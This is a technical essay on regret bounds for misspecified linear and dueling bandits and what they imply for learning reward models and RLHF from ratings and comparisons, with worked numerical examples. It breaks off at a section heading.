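K can be very large. A space with d dimensions has room for only d exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. Random directions are enough. With d = 2,048, the inner product of two random vectors of length 1 is typically about 0.02 in size, and values above 0.25 are extremely rare. A standard lemma guarantees that K suitable vectors exist whenever

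d ≥ 8 ln(K)/ε²

With d = 2,048 and ε = 0.25, K can be e^16, or about 8.9 million, so finding the good action takes about 4.4 million trials on average.

If the reward were exactly linear, the good action could be identified from ratings of the poor ones. Each poor action would have a small reward, such as 0.013 or −0.020, equal to the inner product of its embedding with the good action's. Noise-free ratings of 2,048 actions with linearly independent embeddings would then determine θ. The construction sets all of these small rewards to exactly 0, which changes each by no more than ε but removes all the information in them.

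The problem remains when ε is smaller, because the construction can be scaled down. If the good action has a reward of 0.04 and ε is 0.01, the ratio is the same as before, and finding the good action still takes about 4.4 million trials. A learner that must come within about 4ε of the best action may therefore have to try millions of actions.

Du and colleagues stress that almost any choice of features is hard for this kind of reward, because the construction works with random vectors. Replacing the linear formula with a larger class of functions, such as neural networks, does not help in the worst case, because the larger class contains the linear functions. Du and colleagues also point out that features often come from the last layer of a network, where d is large, so the construction can apply even when ε is small.

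### What a learner can still guarantee

The learner does much better if it accepts an action whose reward is within about ε√d of the best. Lattimore and colleagues prove this with optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics about choosing which measurements to take.

A design is a list of actions to try, with a share of the trials, ρ(a), for each action a. If a also denotes the action's embedding, G is the sum of ρ(a)·aaᵀ over the list. G is like the matrix V in LinUCB, but for an average trial. The uncertainty about an action with embedding b is √(bᵀG⁻¹b). In a theorem published in 1960, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz showed that under the best design, the largest value of bᵀG⁻¹b over all actions is exactly d. That design can need many actions, but some design with at most 4d log log d + 16 actions always keeps the largest value to no more than 2d.

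Under the best design for the outputs A, B and C, the learner tries A in half the trials and C in the other half, and never needs to try B. Then G is half the identity matrix, and bᵀG⁻¹b = d = 2 for all three outputs.

The algorithm tries each action in the short design once, fits θ̂ by least squares with the design's shares as weights, and picks the action with the highest predicted reward. To see how wrong it can be, write the true reward of action a as θ·a + Δ(a), where θ is the best linear approximation and Δ(a) lies between −ε and ε. Leave out noise, which repeated trials can average away. For any action b,

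b·(θ̂ − θ) = Σ ρ(a)·Δ(a)·bᵀG⁻¹a

Each Δ(a) shifts the prediction for b by an amount that depends on bᵀG⁻¹a. In the worst case, every departure has size ε and the sign that pushes the prediction in the same direction. The total shift is therefore at most

ε·Σ ρ(a)·|bᵀG⁻¹a| ≤ ε·√(Σ ρ(a)·(bᵀG⁻¹a)²) = ε·√(bᵀG⁻¹b) ≤ ε√(2d)

The first inequality holds because the average of a set of numbers is never greater than the square root of their average square. The equality follows from the definition of G, and the last step uses the property of the short design. Action b's reward can also depart from the linear formula by up to ε, so the prediction for any action is wrong by at most ε(1 + √(2d)). The learner might underrate the best action by this much and overrate the one it picks by the same amount, so its choice is within 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best.

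The errors can add up this way. After trying A and C, the learner estimates θ̂ = (0.9, 0.2) and predicts 0.84 for B, whose true average is 0.60. The error is 0.24, even though some linear formula is within ε = 0.1 of every output's true average. For this design, bᵀG⁻¹b = 2, so the error can be at most ε(1 + √2), or about 0.241.

For a reward between 0 and 1, the guarantee requires the following:

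| Number of features, d | Trials | Error factor, 2(1 + √(2d)) | ε needed to come within 0.1 of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 630 | 30 | 0.0033 |
| 768 | 5,800 | 80 | 0.0012 |
| 2,048 | 16,700 | 130 | 0.0008 |
| 4,096 | 34,700 | 183 | 0.0005 |

The number of trials is modest and does not depend on K, but the best linear formula must be extremely accurate. With 2,048 features, it has to be within 0.0008 of the true average rating for every output. Checking this for even one output would take hundreds of thousands of yes-or-no ratings, because the average of n such ratings has a typical error of up to 0.5/√n.

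Adding features lowers ε, because a formula with more weights fits better, but it also raises √d. If d doubles, the guarantee improves only if ε falls by more than about 29%. A more complex model can therefore do worse even with unlimited data, as Maran and Szepesvári (2026) observe in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*.

### A loss that more data does not remove

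Lattimore and colleagues turn the design into a bandit algorithm that works in phases. In each phase, the learner computes a design for the actions still in play, tries them in the design's proportions, fits the weights and drops the actions that look clearly worse than the best. Each phase is about twice as long as the one before. Ignoring constants and logarithms of T, the regret is at most

√(dT log K) + εT√d

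The first term is the regret of the staged algorithms for exactly linear rewards. The second grows in proportion to T. Dividing by T gives the average loss per round:

√(d log K / T) + ε√d

Only the first part shrinks as data accumulates. If d = 2,048, K is 8.9 million and ε = 0.001, both parts are about 0.045 after 16 million rounds. After a billion rounds, the first part is below 0.006, while the second is still about 0.045. The two parts are equal when T = log K/ε², whatever d is. Ratings beyond that number improve the guarantee only a little.

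A constant loss per round also violates the condition in Christiano's low-stakes argument that the total shortfall grow no faster than √T. If a linear reward model is even slightly misspecified, the regret bound no longer implies that the average shortfall tends to zero.

The lower bound is also of order ε√d, apart from logarithmic factors. With K = 8.9 million and d = 2,048, no algorithm can guarantee an average loss below 4ε during the first 4.4 million rounds, while ε√d is about 45ε. Most of the difference is a factor of √(8 ln K), about 11 here. The worst case for an embedding of this size is therefore uncertain by roughly a factor of ten. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) proves that when ε exceeds a certain level, which depends on the problem, the features no longer reduce the theoretical minimum number of trials.

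The phased algorithm needs a fixed set of actions, but a language model gets a new prompt, and therefore new actions, in every round. LinUCB can handle changing actions, but Lattimore and colleagues show that it can fail badly when the reward is misspecified. In their example, the true weights are (½, −½). For the first half of the rounds, the learner has only one action per round, with embedding (ε, 0) in odd rounds and (0, ε) in even rounds. The linear formula gives these actions rewards of ε/2 and −ε/2, but departures of size ε reverse both signs. The learner's estimate therefore approaches (−½, ½), with the wrong sign on both weights.

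In the second half, the learner chooses between (2, 1), with reward ½, and (0, 0), with reward 0. It predicts −½ for the better action. If the first half was long enough, the bonus is too small to make up the difference, so the learner picks the worse action every time and loses ½ per round, however small ε is. This happens because the early embeddings are so short that an error of ε is larger than the reward itself, and the learner then extrapolates from them to a much longer embedding.

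Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020) repair the algorithm with a larger bonus in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*. They add ε√t to LinUCB's multiplier β after t rounds, because t departures of size ε can shift the estimate by up to ε√t, measured relative to V. Each round's regret rises by at most about 2ε√T times w, the uncertainty of the chosen action. The sum of w over T rounds is of order √(dT) by the elliptic potential lemma, so the additional regret is of order εT√d. The total regret is d√T + εT√d, up to logarithmic factors, and Zanette and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a lower order. The algorithm needs ε as an input, and Lattimore and colleagues left open whether it could do without it.

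### Why ordinary prediction does better

A linear model can still predict ratings well on average. If the training and test examples come from the same distribution, the average squared error of a least-squares fit to n training examples is of order d/n + ε², with no factor of d multiplying ε². For d = 2,048, ε = 0.05 and a million ratings, the typical error is about 0.07. For the same d and ε, the bandit term ε√d is about 2.3, which is larger than the whole range of a 0-to-1 reward and so gives no guarantee.

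In the construction with 8.9 million actions, a model that predicts 0 for every action is wrong about only one of them. If test actions are drawn uniformly, its average squared error is about one nine-millionth. That error is very low by the usual standards of prediction, but the model is useless for finding the good action.

A bandit's errors affect which actions it chooses, whereas an ordinary predictor's errors do not affect the examples it is tested on. The bandit searches for the action with the highest predicted reward, and that prediction may be high because the action is good or because the model overestimates its reward. The more actions the bandit searches, the more likely it is to find one whose reward is badly overestimated. Du and colleagues describe the difficulty as a distribution mismatch, in which the actions that need accurate predictions are not known in advance.

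Searching only a few candidates limits how much the linear model's error can grow. If the learner picks one of 16 outputs sampled from a language model, any given output is at most 16 times as likely to be its choice as to be a single sample. The average squared error on the chosen outputs is therefore at most 16 times the average on ordinary samples, so the root-mean-square error is at most four times as large. No such bound holds if the learner searches over all possible outputs.

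Published tests of reward models mostly report pairwise accuracy, an average over a set of comparisons. A model can have high accuracy and still have a large ε, because the test set may contain none of the outputs on which the model is most wrong.

### What real embeddings may have that the construction lacks

Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, replied that the hard examples depend on features that carry no information about the reward. Such features can still fit the reward to within ε, but only when there are enough of them that ε√d is at least √(8 ln K). When ε√d is small, the features must be informative, and learning is fast.

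Van Roy and Dong prove this with a learner that always tries the action whose predicted reward differs most across the plausible weight vectors. It finds a nearly optimal action within 3d log(1 + 1/(dε²)) trials. The tolerance is again of order ε√d, up to a logarithmic factor, so they reach much the same conclusion as Lattimore and colleagues without experimental design.

A wide range of ε remains unresolved between the easy and hard cases. Suppose d = 2,048 and the learner must come within 0.25 of the best reward. The experimental design guarantees success if ε is below about 0.0019, while the learner fails on the construction with 8.9 million actions if ε is about 0.06. Neither result covers the values in between, where success may depend on the particular embedding.

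One reason to expect real embeddings to be easier than the construction is that similar texts have similar embeddings. In the construction, no two actions resemble each other, so a learner that sees the rating of one learns nothing about the rest. A good answer to a real prompt usually has many paraphrases that raters also like and that lie close to it in the embedding. A learner that finds a fairly good answer can then look nearby for a better one.

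Nearly all the variation in real embeddings may also lie in far fewer than d directions. If the effective dimension is 100 and ε = 0.25, the lemma no longer provides a large set of nearly perpendicular vectors, and the error factor in the positive result falls from 130 to 30.

The construction also uses exactly those departures from linearity that remove every clue. Zanette and colleagues call this kind of misspecification adversarial and expect their algorithm to do well on less pathological problems. If the departures were unrelated to the embeddings, many of their contributions to the sum Σ ρ(a)·Δ(a)·bᵀG⁻¹a would cancel instead of all having the same sign.

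Lattimore and colleagues also give a measure of amplification for a particular embedding. It is the largest reward that a weight vector can predict for any action while predicting rewards between −1 and 1 for every action the learner has tried. For A, B and C, it is 1.4 when the learner has tried only A and C. If the learner chooses its q trials as well as possible, the measure determines, to within a factor of about two, how accurately the learner can estimate every reward. The measure can be far below √d, but computing it exactly would require checking all possible outputs.

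Two texts can also have almost the same embedding but opposite ratings, as when one of two similar medical answers contains a subtle error. If the weights have to stay moderate, ε is close to 0.5 for such a pair, but the guarantee for a tolerance of 0.25 applies only when ε is at most 0.0019.

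## When departures from linearity cost less, 2020 to 2026

In the worst case, a linear learner whose reward formula is wrong by up to ε loses about ε√d per round, however long it runs. Since 2020, researchers have found conditions under which it loses less, but most of them are unlikely to hold for judgments of text. The most promising approach changes the learner's goal instead of assuming more about the reward, and language-model developers already use that goal for other reasons.

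### Learning without knowing ε

The repaired version of LinUCB requires ε as an input, and nobody can supply its value for text. Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, give an algorithm that achieves the same order of regret, d√T + εT√d up to logarithmic factors, without that input.

The idea resembles the method of Pacchiano and colleagues for choosing β. The learner runs several copies of a bandit algorithm, each tuned to a different guess at ε, and a master algorithm divides the rounds among them according to their rewards. The guesses can be 1, ½, ¼ and so on, down to about 1/√T, below which the misspecification term is smaller than d√T. For a million rounds, 11 copies are enough. Any ε above that level is within a factor of two of some guess, so not knowing ε adds little regret.

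Another improvement is to measure misspecification as an average instead of a maximum. Foster and colleagues do this, and *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability* (2020) uses a very similar measure. One version takes the largest error among the outputs available for each prompt, averages the squares of these errors over all prompts, and takes the square root. Suppose the error is 0.5 for one prompt in 10,000 and 0.001 for the rest. The worst-case ε is 0.5, which gives no guarantee for 2,048 features. The average version is about 0.005, so the penalty ε√d is about 0.23 per round.

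Averaging helps with text. If the learner chooses among 16 sampled outputs, a pair of nearly identical proofs with opposite ratings counts only when the model produces one of them. But the averages can still hide great harm that the learner does on a rare prompt.

Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, get similar guarantees without a master algorithm. Their learner reverts to a good safe policy when there is evidence that misspecification is increasing its regret. For a chatbot, the model already in use would be a natural safe policy. The method needs only ordinary regression on a batch of past data, whereas Foster and colleagues' method needs a predictor that does well on data arriving one example at a time.

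These methods tell the learner how to cope with an unknown ε, but the loss of ε√d per round remains.

### A gap between the best action and the rest

The loss disappears if the best action beats every other by a wide enough margin, or gap. With a good experimental design, the learner's choice is within 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best. If the gap is larger than that, only the best action is close enough, so the learner picks it. This argument therefore requires ε to be below roughly the gap divided by √d. With d = 2,048 features, the gap has to exceed 130ε.

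*Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) summarizes two results of this kind for bandits, both from 2023. Liu and colleagues showed that ordinary LinUCB has sublinear regret when the misspecification is small compared with the gaps. Weitong Zhang and colleagues extended the result to changing contexts, with an algorithm that resembles SupLinUCB but requires the gap as an input.

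Stages help because they limit how many wrong ratings can affect a prediction. In SupLinUCB, a rating enters a stage's data only if the uncertainty w of the chosen action was above that stage's threshold, w₀. By the elliptic potential lemma, the sum of w² within a stage is at most 2d log(1 + T/d), so the stage holds at most n = 2d log(1 + T/d)/w₀² ratings. Departures of size ε in n ratings shift a prediction by at most ε√n times its uncertainty. For a candidate that passes the stage, the uncertainty is below w₀, so the shift is at most

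ε√n·w₀ = ε√(2d log(1 + T/d))

The threshold w₀ cancels. Later stages reduce the error from noise, while the error from misspecification stays near ε√d. If both errors are well below the gap, only the best candidate remains.

For text, the problem is near-ties. Exact ties are harmless because equally good answers earn the same reward. Suppose that for each prompt the learner chooses among 16 outputs whose average ratings are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The best output beats the runner-up by 0.06 on average, but over a million prompts the smallest gap is typically less than a ten-millionth, so no realistic ε satisfies the condition for every prompt.

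Gaps still help on the other prompts. If ε = 0.0001 and d = 2,048, the learner's choice is within 0.013 of the best, so it loses something only when the gap is smaller than that. About 19% of prompts have gaps that small, so the average loss is at most about 0.0025, a fifth of the bound without gaps.

The condition is easier to meet when answers are either right or wrong. Correct answers then all score 1 and wrong ones 0, so the gap is 1 and ε has to be below about 0.0077. But a linear formula would have to score every available correct answer within 0.0077 of 1 and every wrong one within 0.0077 of 0.

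### Wrong predictions that still pick the best action

A learner can predict rewards badly and still rank the best action first. Banerjee and Gopalan describe a set of problems, the robust region, in which the learner ranks the best action first no matter how often it has tried each action. A problem with d features is in this region if, for every set of d actions with linearly independent embeddings, the weights that exactly fit those actions' average rewards rank the truly best action first among all actions.

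This works because any least-squares estimate is a weighted average of these exact fits. The learner's choices only change the weights. If every fit ranks the same action first, so does any average of them.

Suppose that outputs P, Q and R have embeddings (3, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that raters give them averages of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The three exact fits are:

| Outputs fitted | Weights | Prediction for P | Prediction for Q | Prediction for R |
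|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | (0.8, −1.5) | 0.9 | 0.8 | −1.5 |
| P and R | (0.07, 0.7) | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| Q and R | (0.8, 0.7) | 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

P comes first every time, so the problem is in the robust region. But the best linear formula, with weights (0.36, 0.26), is wrong by 0.44 on each of the three outputs, more than four times the gap of 0.1. Banerjee and Gopalan prove that LinUCB still has regret of order d√T on such problems, provided that small changes to the rewards would not take the problem out of the region.

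A smaller ε does not guarantee robustness. Suppose the earlier outputs A, B and C, with embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), have average ratings of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Here ε is only 0.14 and the gap is 0.4. But the weights that fit B and C exactly are (0.475, 0.2), which predict 0.475 for A and 0.5 for B. The problem is outside the region, so the guarantee does not apply.

When contexts change, the condition requires every exact fit to rank the best action first in every context. A thousand prompts with 16 outputs each allow more than 10^2,600 sets of 2,048 outputs. Some of these sets contain near-duplicates, which produce extreme weights. If texts with embeddings (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) have average ratings of 0.8 and 0.7, fitting both exactly requires a second weight of −10, which could reverse the ranking on unrelated prompts. The theorem also assumes a finite set of contexts that all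 keep recurring. Text is therefore unlikely to satisfy the condition. A learner may still do well without it, since the condition covers patterns of trials that no sensible learner would follow.

*Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (Guo and Xu, 2025) gives a small example of how LinUCB can go wrong outside the region. The context is a single number x, equal to −4 or 1 with equal probability. One action earns an average of 1/2 in both contexts and the other earns 1/12. The learner predicts each action's reward as a weight times x, with no constant term, so it cannot represent a reward that is the same in both contexts.

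Suppose the learner mostly takes the better action when x = −4 and the worse one when x = 1. The fitted weights are then about −1/8 for the better action and 1/12 for the worse one. When x = 1, the predicted rewards are also −1/8 and 1/12, so the learner keeps choosing the worse action. The opposite pattern persists in the same way. Either way, the learner loses about 0.21 per round on average.

Guo and Xu ran LinUCB on this problem 2,500 times for 10,000 steps each, and the final policies fell into two separate groups. Chance in the early ratings can therefore decide which policy a developer ends up with. Adding a constant feature would fix this here by making the rewards exactly linear, but nobody knows which features are missing from a text embedding. Guo and Xu also find that policies whose probabilities change smoothly with the estimates tend to be more stable than LinUCB, which switches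 abruptly between actions.

### Sparse weights

The factor √d might shrink if only a few features affect the reward. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (Dong and Yang, 2023) assumes that at most s of the d weights are nonzero and that the learner is not told which ones. It also assumes a fixed action set and, for simplicity, ratings without noise.

Their algorithm lists guesses, each pairing a choice of s features with weights from a fine grid. It repeatedly tries an action on which two remaining guesses disagree by more than 2.5ε, then discards a guess that the rating contradicts. When no such action is left, any remaining guess predicts every reward to within a constant times ε, without the factor √d. However, the number of trials is of order (1/ε)^s times the number of ways to choose s features from d. With d = 2,048 and ε = 0.01, that is about 21 billion trials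 for s = 2 and 3 × 10^24 for s = 5.

Dong and Yang prove that the number of trials must grow exponentially in s if the error has to stay well below sε. If an error of order sε is acceptable, a number of trials polynomial in s/ε is enough. Ignoring constants, that error improves on ε√d when s is below √d, or about 45 for 2,048 features.

Whether weights are sparse depends on the coordinates. Rotating an embedding changes neither ε nor the set of rewards that a linear formula can express, but a 45-degree rotation turns the weights (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71). A list of named features such as length, politeness and factual accuracy might have sparse weights, because raters may care about only a few of them. The coordinates of a language model's hidden state generally have no individual meaning, so there is less reason to expect sparse weights there.

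### Batches and dependent prompts

Two papers from early 2026 make linear bandits more practical but leave the misspecification term essentially unchanged. In one of them, *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026), the algorithm updates the reward model by ordinary regression on batches of past data. It needs only about 20 updates over a million rounds, or about five if the number of rounds is known in advance.

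Qin and Zhang also let the weights vary with the context, which can reduce ε. The weight on "contains code" could then be positive for programming questions and negative for news of a bereavement. The drawback is that the learner must choose from a larger class of reward functions. Misspecification adds ε² to the squared error of the regression, which becomes a loss of order ε√d per round in their general regret bound, as before. The main analysis assumes that prompts arrive independently from a fixed distribution, though an extension allows mild shifts.

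In *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits*, Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli (2026) allow each context to depend on the one before. For every possible weight vector, they average the embeddings of the actions those weights would choose across contexts. These averages form a fixed list, so the learner can treat them as the actions of an ordinary bandit, even though the real actions change every round. The learner also waits before using each rating, to let the dependence between contexts fade.

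The misspecification term is still of order εT√d, with an extra factor of log T if ε is unknown. The bound improves on the earlier one of Foster and colleagues by holding with high probability rather than only on average. However, the contexts must not depend on the learner's actions. In a conversation, the user's next message depends on the model's last answer, so the result fits a stream of separate requests better than a dialogue.

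This work also measures ε, which is rare. The task was to choose up to three of nine microphones to track a vehicle, which gives 129 possible actions. The researchers trained a network to produce 25 features from which a linear formula could predict an action's usefulness, then froze the features. The formula's error was at most 0.125 in 99% of contexts and 0.316 at worst.

With that worst error, ε√d is 1.58, while the usefulness score can be at most 1.65, so the guarantee is almost uninformative for this task. The new algorithms still eventually had lower regret than LinUCB on the true scores. For computational reasons, the researchers ran a simplified version that their theorem does not cover, so the result shows only that learning on misspecified features can go much better than the worst case.

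### Staying close to a reference model

Developers who train a language model to earn a high reward usually also penalize it for drifting away from a reference model, often the same model before this training. The learner then maximizes

E[reward] − KL(π‖π_ref)/η

Here π is the learner's policy, the probabilities it gives to possible outputs, and π_ref is the reference model's policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are, and a larger η lets π differ more from π_ref. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each output by e^(η·reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With η = 10, the odds of an output with reward 1 against an output with reward 0 are about 22,000 times what they are under the reference model.

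Small errors in the predicted reward cause less regret under this goal. A tiny error may make an ordinary bandit switch to a different action, but here, with η = 10, an error of 0.01 changes the odds between two outputs by only about 10%. Because the objective has a smooth maximum at the best policy, a small change from that policy has only a second-order effect on value. If an optimistic learner overestimates rewards by at most e, its regret in that round is at most ηe², or 0.001 for η = 10 and e = 0.01.

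*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to analyze an optimistic learner that knows ε. Its theorem replaces the term εT√d with ηTε². For d = 2,048, ε = 0.001 and η = 10, this would lower the loss per round from about 0.045 to 0.00001. If ε is unknown, the paper proposes running copies of the learner with different guesses for ε, as before.

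But the proof does not justify removing d. It relies on a bound on the total squared uncertainty, presented as standard, but uncertainty is defined differently in that step than in the paper's measure of complexity. For linear rewards, the known steps give a weaker result. Misspecification shifts a prediction by at most ε√T·w, so the squared shift is at most ε²T·w². The sum of w² over all rounds is of order d, up to a logarithm, which gives a total of order ηdTε². In the same example, the loss per round is about 0.02, still less than half of 0.045. This bound is better than εT√d only when ηε√d is below 1.

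The penalty must still depend on d, because the construction with nearly perpendicular embeddings still applies when η is large. Let one of K = d³ actions have reward r and the others 0, let the reference policy be uniform, and let η = 2 ln(K)/r. The best regularized policy then has a value of at least r/2 per round, and a learner still needs on the order of K trials to find the good action. A penalty of ηε² would be about 16r(ln K)²/d, which tends to zero as d grows, while the actual loss does not.

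With a smaller η, the learner no longer has to find the good action to meet the goal. In the example with 8.9 million actions, a uniform reference policy and η = 10, even the best regularized policy picks the good action only 0.25% of the time. A learner that never finds it has a regularized regret of about 0.00025 per round. A learner can therefore have low regularized regret and still miss an excellent answer that the reference model would almost never write.

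Hong and colleagues assume that the reward formula is within ε of the true reward for every output and that the noise in ratings is well behaved. They note that KL regularization can fail to protect against occasional very large errors in the reward. Their learner observes a numerical reward, whereas language-model training often relies on comparisons.

### Choosing between a small and a large embedding

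Whether a lower ε is worth a higher d also depends on how many judgments the developer can collect, because d raises both terms of the regret bound. Suppose a developer can use either 100 features with ε = 0.01 or 2,048 features with ε = 0.001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the average loss per round is d/√T + ε√d:

| Judgments, T | 100 features, ε = 0.01 | 2,048 features, ε = 0.001 |
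|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.20 | 2.09 |
| 100 million | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 10 billion | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| No limit | 0.10 | 0.045 |

The larger embedding has the better bound only after about 1.3 billion judgments, although its ε is ten times smaller. If its ε were above 0.0022, its bound would never be better.

If the learner chooses among only 16 candidates per prompt, a staged algorithm replaces d/√T in the bound with √(d log K/T), where K = 16. The larger embedding then has the better bound after about 1.2 million judgments.

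## Learning from comparisons instead of scores, 2021 to 2026

The bounds so far assume that a rater scores each output on its own, whereas reward models mostly learn from comparisons, which people find easier to make. When rewards are linear, regret bounds for comparisons can grow as slowly with T and d as those for scores. But a comparison gives information only about the difference between two rewards, and very little when one output is much better than the other.

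### Logistic regression on differences

With a linear reward, the Bradley–Terry model becomes a logistic regression on the difference z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂), since raters prefer y₁ with probability σ(θ·z). Let the label be 1 when the rater picks y₁ and 0 when the rater picks y₂. The log-likelihood of a set of comparisons is then

Σ [label × log σ(θ·z) + (1 − label) × log(1 − σ(θ·z))]

The log-likelihood is concave in θ, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. Its gradient is Σ(label − σ(θ·z))·z, so each comparison moves the weights along z, and moves them further when the model gave the observed result a low probability.

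The earlier outputs A, B and C have embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). If θ = (0.9, 0.2), raters prefer A to C with probability σ(0.7), or 67%. Comparisons of A with C, however many there are, determine only that θ₁ − θ₂ = 0.7. Comparing A with B adds the equation 0.2θ₁ − 0.6θ₂ = 0.06, and the two equations give both weights. But raters prefer A to B only 51.5% of the time, so it takes thousands of comparisons to distinguish that from an even split.

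Any feature that depends on the prompt alone has the same value for both outputs, so it cancels in z. If a developer builds the embedding by joining one vector for the prompt to another for the output, only the output's vector remains after the subtraction, and the model ranks any two outputs the same way for every prompt. Products of prompt and output features would solve this, but 50 prompt features and 40 output features already give 2,000 products. A language model's hidden state at the end of the combined text can represent such interactions without anyone listing them.

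The cancellation also hides absolute quality. If both answers to a medical question are dangerous, the rater still picks one, and the label looks the same as if both were good. A developer who wants to know whether the best of 16 answers is good enough to send therefore needs other feedback, such as scores or comparisons between answers to different prompts.

### Contextual dueling bandits

In a dueling bandit, the learner shows two outputs in each round and observes which one the rater prefers. The usual regret is the reward of the best output minus the average reward of the two shown. This regret is zero only when both outputs shown are as good as the best, but the learner can't find out which other outputs are worse by comparing two equally good ones.

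In 2021, Aadirupa Saha proposed an algorithm for the version with contexts and linear rewards. As Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) describe it in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, the learner keeps a set of plausible winners and shows the most informative pair among them, which is the pair whose difference in reward is most uncertain. That uncertainty is w(y, y′) = √(zᵀV⁻¹z), where V is now λI + Σzzᵀ. An output is a plausible winner if no rival's estimated lead over it exceeds β times w for that pair.

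To see why this works, let y* be the best output, y either of the two outputs shown, and y₁ and y₂ the pair. If the estimates are accurate to within βw, then

θ·(φ* − φ) ≤ θ̂·(φ* − φ) + βw(y*, y) ≤ 2βw(y*, y) ≤ 2βw(y₁, y₂)

The second inequality holds because y is a plausible winner. The third holds because y* is a plausible winner too, and the learner chose the pair with the largest uncertainty. The elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of w over all rounds, as it does for LinUCB, so the regret is of order κd√T, up to logarithmic factors, where κ is a constant that comes from the logistic curve.

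Scoring every pair among 16 candidate outputs takes 120 calculations. In *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024), the learner first picks the output with the highest estimated reward, then chooses its opponent optimistically, so it has to score only 15 pairs.

### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

Many developers collect comparisons once and then train on them, so the learning algorithm cannot obtain more. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyzes this case, assuming that the reward is a linear function of a fixed embedding, such as the output of a pretrained language model with its last layer removed.

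They first prove that logistic regression recovers the weights. Let Σ be the average of zzᵀ over n comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, and apart from a small regularization term,

√((θ̂ − θ)ᵀΣ(θ̂ − θ)) ≤ C√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n))

where C is a constant and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the range of possible reward differences. As with the confidence ellipsoid, the estimate is accurate only in directions that the comparisons cover well.

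A policy that picks the output with the highest estimated reward can still do badly. Suppose a dataset contains thousands of comparisons between a good answer and a mediocre one, but only one between the mediocre answer and a bad one. If their true rewards are 1, 0 and −1, the bad answer wins its only comparison with probability 27%. When it wins, and each answer has its own coordinate, raising the bad answer's estimated reward always raises the likelihood, so the fit gives it the highest reward that the limits on θ allow. The policy then picks the bad answer, and more comparisons between the other two do not help. Zhu and colleagues prove that such failures can persist at any sample size. In one problem with four actions, the policy loses at least 0.1 in reward on average for every sample size above 1.

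An offline learner cannot correct an overestimate by trying the output, so it should be pessimistic instead of optimistic. Zhu and colleagues compute the lowest average reward for each policy that is consistent with the confidence ellipsoid, then choose the policy with the highest such value. In effect, they subtract the elliptical bonus instead of adding it. The bad answer in the example then gets a low score because only one comparison supports it.

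The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks as √(d/n), multiplied by a factor that measures how well the data cover the best policy's outputs. If the dataset contains nothing like those outputs, the factor is large and the guarantee is weak. The data need not cover bad outputs, because the pessimistic policy avoids outputs whose reward is uncertain. A matching lower bound shows that the rate is the best possible up to constants.

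Because comparisons reveal only differences, the learner has to measure its uncertainty relative to some reference embedding. If two outputs have embeddings (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparing them gives no information about the first weight. That weight does not affect the choice between them either, and subtracting (1, 0) from both embeddings removes it. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common embedding in the data as the reference.

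Zhu and colleagues also consider raters who rank several outputs at once. For its InstructGPT models, OpenAI split each ranking of K outputs into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treated them as separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that splitting rankings this way also recovers the weights, but that fitting the whole ranking at once gives a less variable estimate when there are enough data.

### When exploration is unnecessary

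Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, study a learner that keeps collecting comparisons and uses Thompson sampling to draw a value function instead of a set of weights. The rater compares each outcome with one from an older policy. Averaged over problems drawn from the learner's prior, the regret is of order √T, multiplied by factors for episode length and the complexity of the function class. The class must contain the true value function and satisfy a closure condition, which matters mainly when an episode has several steps, whereas a single reply can be treated as one step.

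Under the KL-regularized goal, a learner can do without exploration of any kind. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyze the following procedure:

1. Draw one output from the current policy and one from the reference model, and ask which is better.
2. Fit the reward by maximum likelihood, with no bonus or penalty for uncertainty.
3. Set the new policy to the one that would be optimal if the fitted reward were correct, which multiplies each output's reference probability by e^(η·reward) and rescales.

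The regret grows only as log T. This does not contradict the √T lower bounds, which apply to the unregularized goal.

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy gives every output between e^(−η) and e^η times its reference probability. The reference model therefore produces each output at least e^(−η) times as often as the optimal policy does, so sampling from it lets the learner test everything the optimal policy might write. Learning is also easier because small errors in the reward have only a second-order effect under this objective.

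The result assumes that prompts come independently from a fixed distribution and that the learner's model class contains the true preferences exactly, so ε is zero. The regret counts only the learned policy's output, although the rater also reads one from the reference model. A dueling bandit's regret would average over both outputs and grow in proportion to T.

Wu and colleagues' bound for general preferences also contains the factor e^η, which is about 2.7 for η = 1 and about 22,000 for η = 10. If rewards span 5 units instead of 1, the same argument gives a factor of e^(5η), which is about 150 even for η = 1. Greedy sampling is therefore safest when the policy stays close to the reference model.

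### The cost of the logistic curve

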